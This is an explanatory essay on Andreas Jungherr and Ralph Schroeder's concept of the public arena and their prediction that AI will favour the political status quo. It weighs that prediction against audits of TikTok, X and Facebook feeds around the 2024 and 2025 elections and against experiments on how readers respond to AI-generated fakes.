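# Andreas Jungherr and Ralph Schroeder on artificial intelligence and the public arena

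## What the public arena is and how digital media opened it

The public arena, a concept from political communication research, covers the places where a society follows and argues about its politics, from newspapers and broadcasters to search engines and social media platforms. Andreas Jungherr holds a chair in political science at the University of Bamberg and studies how digital media change politics. Ralph Schroeder, a social theorist, has worked at the Oxford Internet Institute since 2004. Jungherr and Schroeder (2023) argue in *Artificial intelligence and the public arena* that AI will strengthen the organisations that control the arena, push challenges to the political status quo out of sight and make the process harder for outsiders to check.

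They had built the framework behind that argument over the preceding five years, and for most of that time they described the opposite trend, in which digital media weakened gatekeepers. Gatekeepers are the editors, party leaders and others with the power to decide which information, people and positions reach a wide audience.

### Definition and functions

Jungherr and Schroeder define the public arena as the connected communication spaces that media structures host. A media structure is any organisation or service that provides such a space, like a newspaper, broadcaster or platform. Media structures enable people to publish, spread, receive and contest information, and also limit these activities. The relevant information is what people need to exercise their rights and duties in pursuit of the public good.

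The more familiar term is the public sphere, which the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed in a 1962 book. Habermas describes where public debate happens and also sets a standard for how people should conduct it, above all that they should argue rationally. Jungherr and Schroeder want to separate the description from the standard, because democratic theorists disagree about the standard. Deliberative theorists want a reasoned exchange of arguments, participatory theorists want as many people as possible to take part, and agonistic theorists think open conflict between adversaries is healthy. Researchers who build one of these ideals into their basic concept often end up defending the ideal or lamenting that reality falls short of it. With a purely structural concept, they can ask who runs the venues, who gets in and what has changed, without having to settle what good debate is.

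The sociologists Jürgen Gerhards and Friedhelm Neidhardt used the word "arena" in 1991 to describe a contest among politicians, factions and interest groups, with the public watching from the gallery. Jungherr and Schroeder also use the word, but they include the public among the participants.

Jungherr and Schroeder do not fully separate structure from standards. "The public good" is a normative phrase, and they grant that they expect the arena to perform certain functions. They only decline to prescribe how people should argue. One drawback is that, as long as people can still see one another and organise, the framework offers little support to critics who think public debate has become stupid or cruel.

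The arena's first function is to make the members of a society visible to one another. Elites become visible to people when politicians compete openly for support, advertise their positions and leave a public record of their actions, which lets journalists and voters supervise them. People become visible to elites when they back a party or join a movement, because that shows how strong each faction is. People also become visible to each other. Someone who airs a grievance in public may discover that others share it, and a political identity can grow from that.

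This visibility is shared unequally. Members of a privileged majority have easy access to the big outlets and sometimes own them. Others gather in niche publications, informal meeting places and internet forums, where they may form counterpublics, groups that make their own space for discussion because the dominant public excludes or ignores them. Jungherr and Schroeder take the idea from the philosopher Nancy Fraser and others. They apply it both to minorities who want fuller rights within the existing political system and to extremists who want to bring that system down.

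The arena's second function is to make room for both the common public and the counterpublics. A society needs common spaces where people can settle what the issues and the facts are before they make decisions that bind everyone. It also needs separate spaces, because a group constantly watched by the majority may never work out what it wants. Jungherr and Schroeder do not try to resolve the conflict between these needs, but ask that the arena provide both kinds of space at different times. Contributions in different media can form a common space by referring to one another, even if people do not all read the same newspaper.

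All of this requires what Jungherr and Schroeder call assessability, which means that outsiders can examine how a media structure works, who governs it and what effects it has.

### The limited attention space

The public arena has room for only so much, an idea already central to Schroeder's earlier theory. In *The internet in theory*, the opening chapter of *Social Theory after the Internet*, Schroeder (2018) describes the media as a transmission belt with limited capacity between citizens and political elites. However many outlets exist, only a few topics and actors can be prominent enough at any one time to influence the political system. Competition for attention is therefore zero-sum, since a newcomer who gains attention takes it from somebody else.

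Schroeder applies the strict version of this claim only to politics. Attention is also scarce in culture and in markets, but a person who finds a new source of music or recipes can spend more time and keep the old ones, and the choice does not affect anyone else. Even Google and Facebook, which compete hard for advertising, are competing for a total amount of attention that users can expand. Politics leads to decisions that bind a whole country, and Schroeder sees no sign that the total amount of political attention has grown. He also rejects the communication scholar W. Russell Neuman's view that politics works well enough as long as ideas compete in a functioning marketplace. He considers this an American view based on an unusually commercial media system, and thinks that ideologies instead compete to dominate.

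*Theories of digital media and politics*, a later section of the same book, adds an exception. The window is zero-sum unless counterpublics enter politics as new forces or new technology broadens what citizens can put into the process. This exception is awkward because it covers the cases that interest Schroeder most. When a populist party breaks through, it may have taken attention from its rivals or widened the window. To tell which, a researcher would need to measure total political attention across all media, online and offline. Rau and Simon (2022), in *Digital Turbulence*, a background paper on digital media and democracy, read Schroeder strictly, as saying that if a new actor gets in, others lose access.

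In his review of the book, Jungherr (2019) called the theory a promising basis for comparing countries, but thought it did not address how companies such as Amazon, Facebook and Google were affecting political organisations and the balance of power. These companies had become gatekeepers of political information and were selling their infrastructure to campaigns.

### How challengers got around the gatekeepers

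If attention is scarce, whoever controls access to the public arena has power over everyone outside it. In *Digital Media and the Surge of Political Outsiders* (2019), Jungherr, Schroeder and the political communication researcher Sebastian Stier try to explain how that power weakened. They focus on challengers, the people, groups or parties that contest the political status quo from outside established institutions.

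Before the internet, challengers needed favourable press coverage, broad social legitimacy or a foothold in an established party. This forced them to moderate, because they had to accept the institutions they depended on. Those who refused usually faded, even after a good first election. Digital media let challengers find supporters, raise money and coordinate volunteers without a party's machinery, and reach an audience without an editor's consent. The press also became easier to provoke. As advertising moved online, newsrooms had a greater need for attention, and an editor who might once have ignored an outrageous claim now expected a competitor to run it anyway.

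Jungherr, Schroeder and Stier describe the rise of a successful challenger in four steps:

1. The challenger wins a place in the limited attention space and so becomes known.
2. The challenger founds a movement or party, or takes over an existing one.
3. The challenger wins a share of political representation and, in most cases, seeks office.
4. The challenger gains influence among those who govern, or holds on to office, in surroundings that the challenger still regards as hostile.

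The last step matters most to their argument. Other scholars had attributed the wave of challengers to economic crisis, the shrinking membership of the old parties or falling trust in the press. Jungherr, Schroeder and Stier accept much of this, but they think it doesn't explain why the new challengers were neither calming down nor disappearing, as earlier ones had.

They compare the United States, Germany and China because the three differ so much. The United States has a presidential two-party system and highly commercial media, Germany has a multi-party parliament and strong public broadcasting, and China has a single ruling party that controls the press. If the same mechanism appears in all three, no one country's institutions can explain it.

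In Germany a party needs 5 per cent of the vote to enter the federal parliament, a moderate hurdle for newcomers. The Pirate Party tried first, and between 2009 and 2013 it won seats in several state parliaments with a promise of open, continuous democracy. Its members debated and decided policy through a program called LiquidFeedback. Then the established parties took up internet policy, the Pirates' own subject. The Pirates had no firm leadership to settle their internal fights and no credible way to agree on positions in other fields, and their support collapsed as quickly as it had grown.

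The Alternative for Germany (AfD) got much further. It began in 2013 as a party opposed to Angela Merkel's euro policy. It narrowly missed entering the federal parliament that year and took 7.1 per cent in the European election of 2014. The anti-immigration wing then won a bitter internal struggle, and in 2017 the party entered the federal parliament with 12.6 per cent of the vote. Facebook was central to this rise. The party used its pages to direct supporters to alternative news sites and to selected stories from the mainstream press, which together gave the impression that the established media were hiding something. Supporters also met like-minded people there, which probably made hesitant ones more willing to speak.

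The AfD also made use of the journalists it attacked. When one of its politicians posted something extreme, reporters quoted it to a far larger audience, and the party presented their criticism as proof of a hostile press. A leaked strategy paper from 2017 shows that the party planned these provocations as a core part of its campaign. By 2019 the party had not completed the fourth step, since it had a large bloc in parliament but was not part of the government.

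The article turns to the United States for a completed version. Barack Obama ran in 2008 as a challenger within his own party, used email lists to build a parallel organisation, and reconciled with the Democratic establishment once he had the nomination. Donald Trump kept attacking his party's establishment and the press as president, because he could not count on the Republican leadership and had to keep his base mobilised. In China, ultranationalists cannot found a party at all, but sympathetic factions within the Communist Party can use their online following as a show of strength.

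These cases show that challengers in very different systems have used digital media to get around parties and the press. They do not establish how much digital media contributed, because the article does not compare these challengers with similar ones who lacked the tools. Germany's history also complicates the argument, since the Greens and the Left Party both began as outsiders and became permanent without relying on digital media. Jungherr, Schroeder and Stier point out that those parties could draw on existing organisations and on sympathetic parts of the mainstream press, which suggests that digital media substitute for allies. Jungherr and his co-authors call digital media a contributing factor and expect many challengers to fail. Rau and Simon put more weight on the failures. They argue that digital technology readily creates political turbulence but often fails to turn it into lasting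 change, with the AfD among the exceptions.

### Disinformation as the wrong diagnosis

By 2021 many journalists, politicians and academics were blaming digital media for a crisis of democracy, usually citing disinformation. In an article that year, Jungherr and Schroeder called the alarm a "moral panic". They argued that the fear went beyond the evidence, though they did not deny that people spread lies on purpose. They thought the fear expressed a vaguer but better-founded sense that the structure of the public arena had changed.

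The studies available to Jungherr and Schroeder in 2021 were few and mostly American, but they consistently found that disinformation reached few people. During the Covid-19 pandemic, David Lazer and colleagues studied Twitter accounts matched to registered US voters and found that between 1.1 and 1.8 per cent of the links these accounts shared led to sites known for disinformation. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues surveyed several countries and found that only minorities in each believed known falsehoods about the virus. Research on the 2016 US election found that the people who saw disinformation favouring the right were mostly committed Republicans, on average older and very interested in politics. These people needed little persuading, and Jungherr and Schroeder concluded that disinformation played a minimal part in Trump's victory.

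That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. Counts of links or page visits measure exposure, not its effect on turnout or the mood of a campaign. They also miss closed messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, as Jungherr and Schroeder acknowledged. The two also allowed that disinformation, or the constant talk about it, might erode trust in institutions over the years, though nobody had yet shown this. The narrower claim that the studies did not justify the scale of the alarm in 2021 is better supported.

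Jungherr and Schroeder wanted to draw attention to the changes in structure, beginning with access. Almost anyone could now publish, but reach depends on amplification, which is whatever widens the audience of something already public. Users amplify a post by sharing it, a platform by ranking it highly, an advertiser by paying for its placement, and a newsroom by reporting on it. On platforms, sharing, ranking and payment are so mixed that users cannot tell why a particular post has appeared. Newsrooms add further distortion when they treat an online trend as public opinion. Rau and Simon explain that this is risky because the people who comment and share lean towards extreme attitudes, while moderates tend not to take part.

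Jungherr and Schroeder compared the organisations that shape the arena to referees, whose rulings count only if the players accept them. News organisations had long taken that acceptance for granted but now had to earn it while facing constant accusations of bias. Platforms had started in other businesses and ended up in this role. Outsiders knew little about who wrote a platform's rules on political advertising, how they differed between countries or who enforced them. Jungherr and Schroeder also saw a conflict of interest in the campaign against disinformation. Tighter limits on speech would return power to news organisations and established parties and reduce the scrutiny they face, and people campaigning for accuracy can end up deciding which political challenges are legitimate.

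The last change was in the ties between publics and elites. Platforms made people's reactions visible, so politicians and reporters could follow them hour by hour. Meanwhile, older ties weakened as parties lost members and local newspapers lost the income that had paid for coverage of local politics. Jungherr and Schroeder advised established parties to address the concerns behind extreme positions and debate them openly, without adopting extremist policies. They warned that parties that shut out voters with these concerns leave them to rivals who are happy to exploit their grievances.

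Jungherr and Schroeder (2021) combined these strands into one framework in *Digital Transformations of the Public Arena*, a 75-page book published online that December and in print in January 2022. They again compared the United States, Germany and China. The framework keeps Schroeder's transmission belt and addresses the complaint in Jungherr's review by placing search engines and social media platforms at the centre, as the infrastructure that increasingly governs what people can see and how far it spreads. The longest chapter, about a third of the book, deals with tensions in the arena. Their article on AI takes its definition of the public arena from this book.

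Before they turned to AI, Jungherr and Schroeder believed that the old gatekeepers had lost much of their hold and that platforms were gaining a new kind of influence. On balance, they welcomed the opening of the arena. The 2019 article ends by suggesting that noisier and less polite competition might be "an invigorating stimulus". In 2023 they still thought that Habermas, who had recently warned of decline, was misreading much of the evidence, and they pointed to marginalised groups that had gained a voice. They counted it as a real cost that the opening had also let in parties hostile to liberal democracy, but they still preferred an unruly arena to one in which established institutions had more say over who may speak.

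## How AI decides what people see, and why the authors expect it to favour the status quo

Jungherr and Schroeder submitted their article on AI in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and revised it in April 2023. The published version describes three roles for AI in the public arena: shaping what people see and how they behave, generating content, and communicating with people directly. They consider shaping perhaps the most pervasive role and also the most hidden, and much of their case that AI will favour the status quo depends on it.

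### Hand-written and learned rules

An algorithm is a fixed series of steps for solving a problem. A platform's engineers can write a ranking rule themselves. In the article's example, the rule treats a reply to a tweet as four times as relevant as a retweet. A post with 10 replies and 5 retweets then scores 45, and a post with 2 replies and 30 retweets scores 38. The first post ranks higher although fewer people reacted to it. Anyone who can read the rule can see why, and can object that many replies are angry.

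With machine learning, engineers write a procedure for finding a rule. They supply records of past posts and how users responded to them, and the system learns which features tend to go with a response. It then applies this pattern to new posts. No engineer has to decide how much a reply should count, and it may be hard for anyone to state the rule the system has found.

In practice, platforms combine the two methods. Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023, and *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, by the New York University research centre CSMaP, lists the weights: a like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered as 75. Twitter multiplied each weight by a learned prediction of how likely the user was to take that action, and added the results. If a user has a 2 per cent chance of replying to a post and a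 1 per cent chance of retweeting it, the post scores 27 × 0.02 + 0.01, or 0.55, counting only those two actions. A post with a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply and a 10 per cent chance of a retweet scores about 0.24.

X, formerly Twitter, has since come to rely more on machine learning. *x-algorithm*, the documentation from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, describes a system without any "hand-engineered feature", in which a model based on the company's Grok language model uses a person's history to predict their responses. The final score is still a weighted combination of those predictions, so the weights determine which kinds of behaviour count most. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, reports that X appears to have left the weights out of its January 2026 code release.

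Learned ranking could show an unusual post to few people. In an invented example, a platform has 1,000 showings to divide between two new posts. One is a joke about a party leader, similar to thousands of earlier posts that drew responses from 6 in every 100 viewers. The other is a complaint by tenants in one town, written in local slang. The system has few similar posts to compare it with and predicts responses from 3 in every 100 viewers, so it gives the joke 900 showings and the complaint 100.

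Suppose one in five of the affected tenants would respond to the complaint, but only one in a hundred other people would. If 5 of the 100 viewers are affected tenants, the complaint gets about two responses. The system lowers its prediction to 2 per 100 and shows the complaint to only 50 people in the next round, and about one of them responds. If the platform had shown it to 100 affected tenants, about 20 would have responded and the complaint would have beaten the joke, but the system never collects the data that would show this.

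Platforms can weaken this loop by trying out unfamiliar material. Earlier research cited in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) suggests that TikTok devotes 30 to 50 per cent of its recommendation feed to a user's known interests and the rest to new material. That would give the tenants more chances, although a video that is new to a user can still be of a very common kind.

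### Why learning from the past might favour the status quo

Jungherr and Schroeder argue that to learn well from data, a system needs plenty of machine-readable data that document the subject objectively, and the link between the inputs and the outcome must stay stable over time. Values also matter, because sometimes people do not want the future to repeat the past. All of these conditions are hard to meet in politics, where new movements leave few records, alliances and issues change, and a group that the press ignored for decades may be demanding coverage.

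Jungherr and Schroeder draw two conclusions from this. First, learned systems are inherently conservative, in the sense that they repeat what worked before, whichever party that helps. Second, these systems pull toward the average. When a system has little information about a case, it relies on what is typical of similar cases and loses what made this one distinctive. In translation, for example, a language model should handle a standard news item well, but it may remove the idiosyncrasies of an opinion piece or the cultural codes a group uses to voice a grievance.

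The second claim accurately describes prediction from scarce data, but it does not follow that a feed will consist of average posts. A ranking system picks the posts with the highest predicted response. If provocative posts have drawn strong reactions before, it will pick provocative posts again. Such a system could therefore hurt an unfamiliar challenger, like the tenants, and help one who is famous for causing outrage.

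Generated text has a similar complication, because its uniformity depends on how the model is set to choose words, on later training and on what the user asks for, as well as on the original data. Suppose 70 of 100 earlier texts use the usual name for a protest and 30 use the name its organisers prefer. A model that always chooses the likelier word will never use the organisers' name, whereas one that chooses words in proportion to their probability will use it about 30 times in 100. Jungherr and Schroeder leave room for such differences when they write that systems drift to the average "absent some correction".

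They also described the AI of 2023 as narrow, meaning that developers built each system for a single or limited task. That description is out of date, because one general-purpose model can now write software, prove new theorems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such models can also sort political material without specific training for the task. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) had three of them classify videos by topic and political stance, working directly from the Arabic rather than from a translation. Where a video took a clear stance, the models' majority label matched the known side of the account in 93.4 per cent of Arabic videos and 92.6 per cent of English ones. This shows that models can detect political signals in more than one language, at least on heavily covered conflicts, but it does not test whether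 they preserve those signals when they write.

A model can also do things it doesn't do by default. A capable model can faithfully keep a speaker's slang when asked to, but may produce standard prose if the user asks only for a clearer text. A platform that uses such a model to predict engagement will still rank posts by engagement, however well the model can interpret them. Better models therefore make scarce data less of a problem, but they don't settle whether a platform should repeat past patterns.

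### What the authors expect platforms to do

The first effect Jungherr and Schroeder expect is on how feeds rank posts. Feeds used to show mostly posts from accounts a user followed, so a small publisher could build an audience over years. Newer feeds select individual posts by their content and how people interact with them. On X, only about 20 per cent of posts in the default feed come from accounts the user follows, according to *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (Prama, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025). Jungherr and Schroeder predict that attention will concentrate on a few established media brands, with stray posts from many sources in between, and that small outlets and individual creators will struggle to earn a living.

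Moderation is the second way AI could favour the status quo. Companies train software on examples of harmful or illegal posts and use it to block similar material before publication or remove it afterwards. A filter that has learned only the surface features of banned material could also remove footage of police brutality, which can look like any other violent footage, and posts by protesters who offend people on purpose. Jungherr and Schroeder expect political speech on the main platforms to become "homogenous and safe" over time.

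Finally, AI can favour the status quo by changing what people have an incentive to publish. News organisations can use it to work out which stories recommender systems promote and advertisers want to appear beside, and then produce more of those stories. Smaller creators will do this too, instead of slowly building an audience. When editors, engineers and users all adjust to the same signals, fewer topics and voices remain central to the public arena. Outsiders who find they are left out may reject it and look for other ways to gain power, which makes conflict more likely.

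Jungherr and Schroeder warn that such a shift could go unnoticed, because nobody has a true distribution of political content to compare a feed with. Researchers who audit platforms have to choose a substitute. Some use what parties uploaded, while others use a chronological feed or the feeds of test accounts with opposite political interests.

### Whether challengers lost reach

The German federal election of February 2025 is a good test because it pitted governing parties against several challengers. *Democracy in the feed* (Jensen, Schrödel and Freihse, 2025) reports on a University of Potsdam study that used 268 automated profiles on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X in the month before the vote. The profiles imitated users aged 21 to 25 with different interests and political leanings. For TikTok, the researchers compared each party's share of the videos that official party accounts uploaded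 with its share of the party videos that appeared in the feeds. The last column shows the second share divided by the first.

| Party | Share of uploads | Share of feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 9.7% | 27.6% | 2.8 |
| BSW (left-wing populist) | 3.1% | 8.3% | 2.7 |
| AfD (far right) | 21.5% | 37.4% | 1.7 |
| SPD (Social Democrats) | 24.1% | 14.1% | 0.6 |
| Greens | 16.8% | 6.3% | 0.4 |
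| CDU/CSU (Christian Democrats) | 17.1% | 4.9% | 0.3 |
| FDP (liberals) | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.2 |

Every party on the fringes gained and every centrist party lost, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple reading of the 2023 article. Tone may be part of the reason. Between 70 and 90 per cent of the posts by the three parties that gained were negative or critical. The other parties posted such material less often. Popularity alone does not explain the pattern, since the SPD also had many views, likes and comments but appeared relatively rarely.

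Prama and colleagues found a similar tilt on X. They set up two accounts that followed the same 64 politicians from eight parties and saved the top of each feed every half hour from 3 to 31 January 2025. AfD politicians wrote 15.2 per cent of the politicians' posts but 37.9 per cent of those in the default feed. For the BSW, the figures were 1.4 and 10.6 per cent. Politicians from the SPD, which led the government, wrote 12.5 per cent of the posts but 1 per cent of those in the default feed.

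Comparing two nearly identical accounts can show that a skew existed, but not whether it came from learned ranking, the owner's preferences or enthusiastic supporters. Musk had endorsed the AfD in December, engagement with its leader's posts then jumped, and Musk's own account appeared most often in the test feeds. Posts from the AfD, the BSW and the CSU (the CDU's Bavarian sister party) appeared more often than their engagement would predict, but the statistical model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation, and party membership only about 1 per cent.

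Some of the AfD's visibility also comes from its own efforts. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Digitalisiert, politisiert, polarisiert*, the full version of the Potsdam study, attributes the party's dominance partly to starting early and using the platforms heavily. In *#bundestagswahl*, Kinast and Marquart examined nearly 48,000 TikTok posts from the campaign and found that the AfD led the party hashtags throughout. This finding is about what people posted, before any ranking. Jensen and colleagues add that AfD members build their parliamentary speeches in segments of 60 to 90 seconds so that the party can cut provocative statements into clips. Jungherr and Schroeder predicted this imitation of algorithmic signals, but here a challenger is using it to get noticed.

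In the United States, the evidence points to an advantage for the right, which is not the same as an advantage for challengers. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarises an experiment on about 2 million Twitter users, some of whom received a chronological feed. The algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but the researchers found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. The experiment predates Musk's purchase of Twitter.

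For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with test accounts that first watched either Republican or Democratic material. Over 27 weeks, the Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more content from their own side than the Democratic accounts did from theirs. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5 per cent more from the opposing side, most of it attacking Democrats. The differences came mainly from Republican channels that already had a large reach. In an accompanying article, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team acknowledges that the supply of partisan videos was already uneven. Republicans were the opposition in 2024 but also one of the country's two established parties, so the result is weak evidence about what happens to political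 outsiders.

By April 2026 the Republicans were in government, and Ibrahim and Girmay tested the common accusation that TikTok quietly hides critics. They recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts and compared supporters of President Trump with his opponents, and pro-Israel with pro-Palestinian accounts. When they pooled all the hourly counts, the difference in reach looked overwhelming, with a less than 1 in 10^140 probability of arising by chance if the two sides were equal. But hourly counts for the same video are nearly identical, and the difference disappeared once the researchers used a single value for each account. Opposition accounts even drew more reactions per view.

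Their finding rules out only large gaps. Within its margin of error, the pro-Trump or pro-Israel side could still come out ahead in roughly three-quarters of pairings between opposing accounts. Data on immigration enforcement were too limited to support any conclusion. The statistical warning also applies to the German audit of X, whose model counts 46,697 posts from about 500 accounts.

These audits contradict the idea that learned ranking generally makes challengers less visible. Challengers who provoke strong reactions can gain reach even while they attack the system. The audits provide much less evidence about people like the tenants in the invented example, because researchers choose parties and accounts they already know. The prediction could still hold for groups too new or too unusual to have left a record of engagement, and testing that would require following small accounts from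 their first post.

### Established media and small creators

Evidence from X goes against the forecast that established brands would win attention. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts under each setting. News organisations supplied 26.7 per cent of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3 per cent in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent.

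The same data give some support to the worry about small creators. The median post in the algorithmic feed had 933 likes, against 40 in the chronological feed. Part of this gap must come from age, since a chronological feed shows the newest posts first, and those have had less time to collect likes. Still, a system that selects for predicted engagement appears to concentrate attention on posts that are already popular, even when traditional media did not write them.

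Following an account still matters. Gauthier and colleagues found that users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists and moved toward conservative positions on several current issues, but their party loyalty did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. In Germany, 60 per cent of the young people surveyed for Das Progressive Zentrum's *How to Sell Democracy Online (Fast)* (2025) followed political influencers, while 38 per cent followed parties or politicians. These influencers still have audiences of their own, although the survey does not show how many are small or earn enough to continue.

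Established media can lose visibility when a platform chooses to show less news, as happened on Facebook. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) collected more than 5 million posts by 40 US news organisations. Reactions to these posts fell by 78 per cent between 2021 and 2024, even though the outlets kept posting and reactions to other pages, such as those of shops and sports leagues, rose. The researchers attribute the fall to the decision by Meta, Facebook's owner, to show less news and politics.

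*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports a much smaller effect from Meta's February 2021 change, a fall of about 0.4 to 0.6 per cent in the number of political posts that users saw. The 78 per cent figure covers reactions to news pages over four years of repeated changes, whereas this one covers political posts from any source after a single change. Reactions can also fall faster than views if Facebook shows news to people who care less about it. The 78 per cent figure is therefore strong evidence that news organisations lost prominence on Facebook, but weaker evidence that politics as a whole disappeared.

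### Looser moderation since 2025

In January 2025, after Trump's election victory, Meta relaxed its moderation standards and stopped limiting political content. Talaga and colleagues found that reactions to news then rose, especially for low-quality outlets, which Meta had previously suppressed the most. Their data cover only the first weeks, ending in mid-February 2025. The policy change still contradicts the expectation that platforms would keep moving toward safe and uniform speech.

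Political speech was not especially safe before that either. In *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025) studied 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones drew more engagement despite TikTok's moderation. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at Leibniz-HBI, argues that Musk no longer needs programmers to write a preference for right-wing posts into X's code, because its new ranking model has learned to favour the anger that keeps people on the platform. Outsiders cannot confirm this without the model's weights or training data, but it fits the German results better than a pull toward moderate speech does.

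A platform could still submerge political messages less visibly, by steering users away from politics altogether. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) traced chains of recommendations that began with short videos on Taiwan's election and the South China Sea dispute. Political content fell sharply as the chains went on, and entertainment dominated the Taiwan chains after the first recommendation. This would hide a challenger's message even if no filter flagged it as offensive, but it would also hide a government's message.

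Meta's reversal also gives reason to separate two ideas that the 2023 article joins, that AI increases control over the public arena and that it favours the status quo. Automated moderation has not locked platforms into ever stricter limits on speech, since management can loosen them within weeks. Throughout, Meta kept the power to raise or lower the visibility of news and politics for a whole country. Jungherr and Schroeder were right to expect more control, but the evidence so far suggests that its political direction depends more on what owners want and what users react to than on any built-in bias towards the status quo.

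## AI-written content and chatbots that answer in place of links

Jungherr and Schroeder see generative AI as a second reason to expect tighter control over the public arena, independent of how platforms rank posts. They think people may come to want more control because AI-written material will make open spaces harder to trust. They also expect chatbots to take readers and income from the organisations that produce news.

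### From a flood of content to trusted outlets

Jungherr and Schroeder first consider how AI lets anyone cheaply produce large amounts of plausible text and images, whether to deceive people or without checking the facts. They see little harm in routine uses, such as software that writes a match report from the score, but they worry about unreliable material and about "flooding the zone", which means publishing so much that the public cannot agree on what has happened or what matters. If platforms fail to cope, or people think they are failing, people will trust open spaces less as places to learn about the world. They may then turn to outlets with strong editorial control, and gatekeepers would regain some of the power they lost to digital media. That would happen only if people believed those outlets were free of AI errors.

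The article also describes a different possible outcome, in which rival AI systems label each other's output as false until people doubt that anyone can establish the facts, and each political camp retreats to its own news sources and AIs. Jungherr and Schroeder do not say how likely each outcome is, but their conclusion that control will grow depends on people turning to vetted outlets.

Researchers cannot tell from audience figures alone whether a news outlet is becoming more of a common space or one side's outlet. Suppose 40 of 100 left-wing voters and 40 of 100 right-wing voters read a public broadcaster's website, and after a wave of fakes its audience grows from 80 to 100. The site has become more of a common space if 50 voters from each side now read it, but it is turning into one side's outlet if its readers are 70 left-wing and 30 right-wing voters. To find out which is happening,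 researchers would have to follow the same people over time and record their politics, the outlets and chatbots they use, and whose corrections they accept.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, expects an outcome closer to the partisan retreat. He sees generative AI as the next step after search engines and social media, which already let information bypass traditional gatekeepers. Because a chatbot can tailor its answers to each user, he thinks it could create narrower echo chambers than social media did. Abiri agrees that a few companies are gaining power, but he expects editors to lose out. His argument is also a forecast, and which of the two accounts proves right depends on how people respond to AI content.

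AI-written posts on Medium, Quora and Reddit rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, according to research cited by Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*. They examined the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025. Just over two-thirds addressed AI content explicitly, mostly by applying existing rules to it or requiring labels. A few also limited how much creators could earn from it. Platforms are therefore trying to adjust, although their written rules do not show how well they enforce them.

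### What readers do when they worry about fakes

The best test of the turn to trusted outlets is an experiment with 17,199 readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest newspaper apart from the tabloids. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for the newspaper, describe it in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. In February and March 2025, each reader received one of two picture quizzes at random. One group tried to spot the AI-generated image in each of three pairs, and the other tried to name the countries where photographs were taken. The first group answered correctly 28 per cent of the time, while guessing among the four possible answers would have scored 25 per cent.

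The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations and slightly lowered their trust in news outlets, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. But among roughly 6,000 readers whose behaviour the newspaper could track, those who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5 per cent more visits over the next three days. After five months, about 3 in 100 of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4 in 100 in the other group.

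Campante and colleagues explain this combination with a simple model. Readers prefer reliable sources, and AI makes every source less reliable, but it does less damage to outlets that check their material. Suppose a newspaper gets 2 stories in 100 wrong and a social media feed gets 10 wrong. If fakes raise these numbers to 3 and 20, readers have reason to trust the newspaper less but more reason to prefer it to the feed. The model predicts that demand for the newspaper would fall if AI damaged both equally. Jungherr and Schroeder set a similar condition, but in this model a newspaper need only seem less affected by AI than the alternatives, not untouched by it.

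The experiment gives weaker support to the idea that people leave open spaces. Subscribers made up 94 per cent of the quiz-takers, and visits did not increase among light readers. The quiz made existing customers more loyal, but it did not win over people who get most of their news elsewhere. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no effect on concern about misinformation. The team has not yet studied how partisanship changes the response, so it cannot tell whether people in general turn to trusted outlets or only one political camp does.

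The same suspicion can also hurt vetted outlets, apparently even those that never use AI images. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI image. On average, the choice of picture barely affected demand for the outlet's newsletter. But people who thought the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was real, and many people mistook the real photograph for an AI image. Some of those who suspected AI may have already disliked the outlet and judged its picture accordingly.

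Warnings can have a similar side effect. In *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), researchers at the University of Amsterdam tested whether teaching people about generative AI helps them tell true news from false. According to the paper's subtitle, information about the technology made news less believable.

Outside experiments, people show no sign of a general move to vetted outlets. The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found trust in news at its lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015. For the first time, social media and video networks were the most widely used source of news. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) gives the figures as 54 per cent for these networks, 52 per cent for television and 51 per cent for news organisations' own websites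 and apps. Other causes, such as the popularity of short videos, could be hiding a smaller move back to vetted outlets in response to AI fakes, but any such effect is too weak to reverse the shift to platforms.

### Elections and influence campaigns

In 2023 Jungherr and Schroeder called the fear of bots and deepfakes exaggerated, in line with their 2021 article on disinformation. They described both as "at best a nuisance at present" but acknowledged that better AI could make the problem larger. In *Political Disinformation*, a later overview of the research, Jungherr still warns against more alarm than the evidence supports.

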